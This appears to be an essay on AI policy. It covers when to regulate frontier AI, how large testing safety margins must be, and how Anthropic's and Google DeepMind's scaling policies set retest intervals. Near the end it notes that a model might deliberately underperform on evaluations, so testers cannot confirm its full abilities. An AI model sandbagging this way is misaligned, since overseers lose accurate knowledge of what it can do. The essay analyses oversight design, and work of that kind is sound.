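The best case for delaying rules starts with how quickly early ones can go out of date. SB 1047 used a training compute threshold just before o1 made that measure less useful. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that when legislators first proposed such thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training used about 99% of training compute. By mid-2025, observers thought post-training used 10 to 20%. A law based on compute would also have to specify whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Legislators who wait can learn which measures matter. If progress is gradual, weaker versions of a dangerous ability should appear first, and regular retests with a safety margin should be enough to catch them.

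Whether it is safe to wait for a warning before acting depends on how long the response takes. Suppose the first clear warning comes when the best models reach a tenth of the time horizon considered hazardous. That leaves 23 months if horizons double every seven months, 13 months if they double every four, and less than 10 if they double every 89 days. If a law takes 18 months to pass and bring into force, waiting leaves enough time only at the slowest of these rates.

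The skeptics' case also depends on someone running the retests and acting on the results. A company can drop a voluntary test when it becomes inconvenient, so their case supports a light rule rather than no rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critical of compute thresholds, reach a similar position. They want to regulate the largest AI developers as companies, perhaps identified by their yearly research spending. They think the main task of regulation for now should be to help the public and the government understand the risks before clearly dangerous abilities appear.

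People who want stronger rules sooner can accept all the evidence for the trends. Forecasts based on the trends have been off by months, mostly because they predicted slower progress than occurred, so developers need a margin. If models are approaching a hazardous level on a predictable schedule, that is a reason to start preparing, because some safeguards take a long time to build and better security is of little use once someone has stolen a model's weights. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) expected the protections for its next risk level to take substantial effort, investment and planning.

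A government that acts early may spend heavily preparing for the wrong danger. "If-then" commitments like Anthropic's reduce that risk by delaying expensive safeguards until tests show they are needed, but someone still has to decide how far below the hazardous level the safeguards should start.

### How large a safety margin has to be

A safety margin is the distance kept between measured ability and a hazardous level. It has to cover the progress that developers make before the next test, as well as anything that others can get out of a model that the testers could not. Suppose the best measured horizon is *h*, it doubles every *T* months, and the next test is Δ months away, with *g* again standing for what better elicitation could add. Just before the next test, the best achievable horizon would be

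*h* × *g* × 2^(Δ/*T*)

For this to stay below the hazardous level *H*, *h* must be below *H*/*M*, where the margin *M* is *g* × 2^(Δ/*T*). With six months between tests (Δ), a seven-month doubling time (*T*) and an allowance of *g* = 2, the horizon grows 1.8-fold between tests, so the margin is about 3.6. The table gives the margin for other intervals and trends, also with *g* = 2.

| Time between tests | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | 89-day doubling |
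|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 3.6 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| 12 months | 6.6 | 16 | 34 |

If a time horizon of 100 hours were hazardous and tests were six months apart, safeguards would have to start when the measured horizon reached 28, 18 or 12 hours, depending on the trend. METR's tasks in early 2026 could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a tester using them could not have told when a model reached 18 or 28 hours.

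The choice of trend matters more than a modest improvement in scaffolds. With six months between tests, assuming the fastest trend instead of the slowest multiplies the margin by 2.3, while a new scaffold that lengthens horizons by a quarter multiplies it by only 1.25. This holds only if the testers already use a competent scaffold. If a better one could lengthen the horizon tenfold, as Starace's largest difference would imply under METR's formula, the scaffold would matter far more than the trend.

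Suppose a tester assumes a seven-month doubling time and sets the margin at 3.6, but horizons are really doubling every 89 days. If outsiders also achieve the full twofold gain, the margin lasts two and a half months instead of six. If the tester makes the opposite mistake, preparing for 89 days when the true figure is seven months, safeguards start about 21 months before the measured horizon reaches the hazardous level, although 13 months would have been enough.

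Testing more often makes both mistakes smaller. When tests are three months apart, the margin required under the fastest trend is only one and a half times the margin required under the slowest, but this ratio rises to more than five when tests are a year apart. A regulator who cannot tell which trend will hold may therefore gain more from frequent tests than from a better forecast.

This calculation leaves out measurement error, which could be as large as the margin itself. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was five and a half times the estimate, although that estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The calculation also assumes the hazardous level is known. If it is known only to within a factor of ten, a cautious tester has to measure the margin from the bottom of that range.

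### Anthropic's retest rules

Developers' safety policies have included both retest intervals and margins, but in different units. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the training compute a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

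Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute: a factor of 4 to cover the gap between tests, multiplied by a factor of 1.5 so that training could continue while the tests were running. To account for elicitation, it counted a model as dangerous if post-training costing less than 1% of the model's total training cost could make it so, but it considered only the best techniques it knew of at the time. Anthropic also promised internal forecasts before each training run, mainly to inform executives and the board.

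These rules work only if dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute and testers can tell how far below a given level a model is. Anthropic admitted in its October 2024 safety policy that its techniques could not confidently predict that margin. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk of doing without a measured margin was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, which is the skeptics' first premise.

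Some of Anthropic's tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. An employee who had worked on the update said, in a discussion of the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were far enough below the hazardous levels that better elicitation would probably not have pushed them past those levels. The safety margin was large enough only because the models of 2024 were still weak.

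At the same time, Anthropic lengthened the interval for fine-tuning and elicitation gains from three months to six. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. That was sensible, since careful testing can reduce the elicitation allowance, *g*. But the change came a month after OpenAI released o1-preview, when progress was speeding up. At a four-month doubling time, the longer interval raises the necessary margin from 3.4 to 5.7. To offset that, more careful testing would have had to reduce *g* from 2 to about 1.2.

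Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold and six-month triggers. Anthropic counted elicitation gains in calendar time because it had no way to measure them more precisely. The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a hazardous level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic left some headroom for later fine-tuning or theft, though it said these effects were very hard to estimate. The rule therefore allowed for ordinary progress in post-training but excluded the surprises in dispute.

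That version also required informal forecasts of how much elicitation would improve and how the model would score in the next round of tests. Anthropic hoped such forecasts would one day be reliable enough to use in judging risk, which suggests that in 2025 it did not yet base safety decisions on them.

Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to setting a warning level on METR's scale. It treated the company's two levels for automated AI research as out of reach as long as a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Six months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of more than five hours on METR's tasks. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out the lower level with confidence, and the judgment had become more subjective than it would have liked. The task-length test could give an early warning,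 but it could not show how far a model still was from either level.

Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. Under the version in force from July 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The timing rules contain no compute trigger or numerical margin. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

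This is more honest about how little the tests can establish, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed promises to check. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly favours candour about constraints over commitments that a company will not keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

The new policy also uses a trend as part of its definition of a hazardous level. Anthropic will treat AI research as dangerously automated if the overall rate of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. METR estimated that the recent speed-up at Anthropic was close to a doubling,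 so the choice of baseline period could decide whether a model counts as dangerous.

### Google DeepMind and the European code

Google DeepMind took a similar approach in May 2024, aiming to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its "early warning" tests would flag a model that might reach a critical capability level, its term for a hazardous level of ability, before the next round of tests. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the intervals were an aim rather than a commitment.

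When it announced the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) also pointed to research on estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. Any margin needs such a method, because failure alone does not show how close the model is to success.

The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, allows the company to test more often, or lower the score that triggers an alert, if the rate of progress makes its safety margin inadequate. This responds to the forecasting errors of 2025 better than a fixed margin would have, provided that someone notices the faster progress in time. METR and AISI noticed the faster rates they measured only after the models that caused them had arrived.

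In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to its framework. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's account of the change, these levels trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level. An intermediate level acts as a margin defined in words and does not require a growth rate. However, somebody still has to judge when a model has reached it, and a fast-improving model could pass both the tracked and critical levels between two tests.

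The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also requires monitoring after release, as Goemans and colleagues note. Monitoring can catch gains that testers failed to allow for, although some users may already have access to the new ability by then. Goemans and colleagues also suggest a more practical standard for elicitation, in which testers would ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do.

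This would give *g* a clearer meaning. The allowance might be small for a lone amateur with six months and much larger for a well-funded state programme. Goemans and colleagues warn that even with this standard, developers may not be able to anticipate everything others could achieve.

### Making developers state their assumptions

Each of these policies depends on assumptions about future progress that outsiders find hard to examine. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that wherever regulation relies on tests of AI models, developers should have to publish and justify those assumptions, and outside experts should review the justifications. The paper lists three assumptions about existing models and seven about future ones.

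Several of the seven things a developer would have to show correspond to parts of the skeptics' reply. The developer would have to show that it tracks everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as compute, and that its forecasts are accurate enough to rely on. It would also have to show that weaker abilities that serve as warnings always come before dangerous ones, with a large enough gap for its tests to catch the warning in time.

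Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify the first of these assumptions if they had to report honestly what goes into their models. They saw no way to justify the assumption about the gap, because nobody could predict its size or even whether it would exist. Forecasters also had no track record, and there might be too few generations of models to build one before dangerous models arrived.

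The short record of forecasts made since then can't justify a claim that forecasts are exact, but it can help justify a margin. For example, a developer might say that it tests every six months, expects horizons to double no faster than every four months, and allows for a twofold gain from elicitation. Outsiders could calculate the resulting 5.7-fold margin, compare the growth rate with METR's latest figures, and try to get more than a twofold gain from elicitation. If a new model arrived well above the trend, the developer would have to revise its statement.

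Elicitation is easier to justify for misuse than for the danger of a model acting on its own. Testers studying misuse can have advantages that ordinary users lack, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training. But a model acting on its own might deliberately do badly on the test, so Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to show that testers have found its full abilities. The trend doesn't solve this problem, because it is built from the same kind of test scores.

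The penalty is the hardest part of the proposal to accept. Barnett and Thiergart would let regulators halt the development of high-risk systems unless reviewers judged the assumptions very likely to hold. They say developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, so a strict version of the rule could stop frontier development at once. Skeptics could fairly call that a moratorium. But a government could require the published assumptions and outside review without the automatic halt, which would give it better evidence for deciding whether a pause was necessary.
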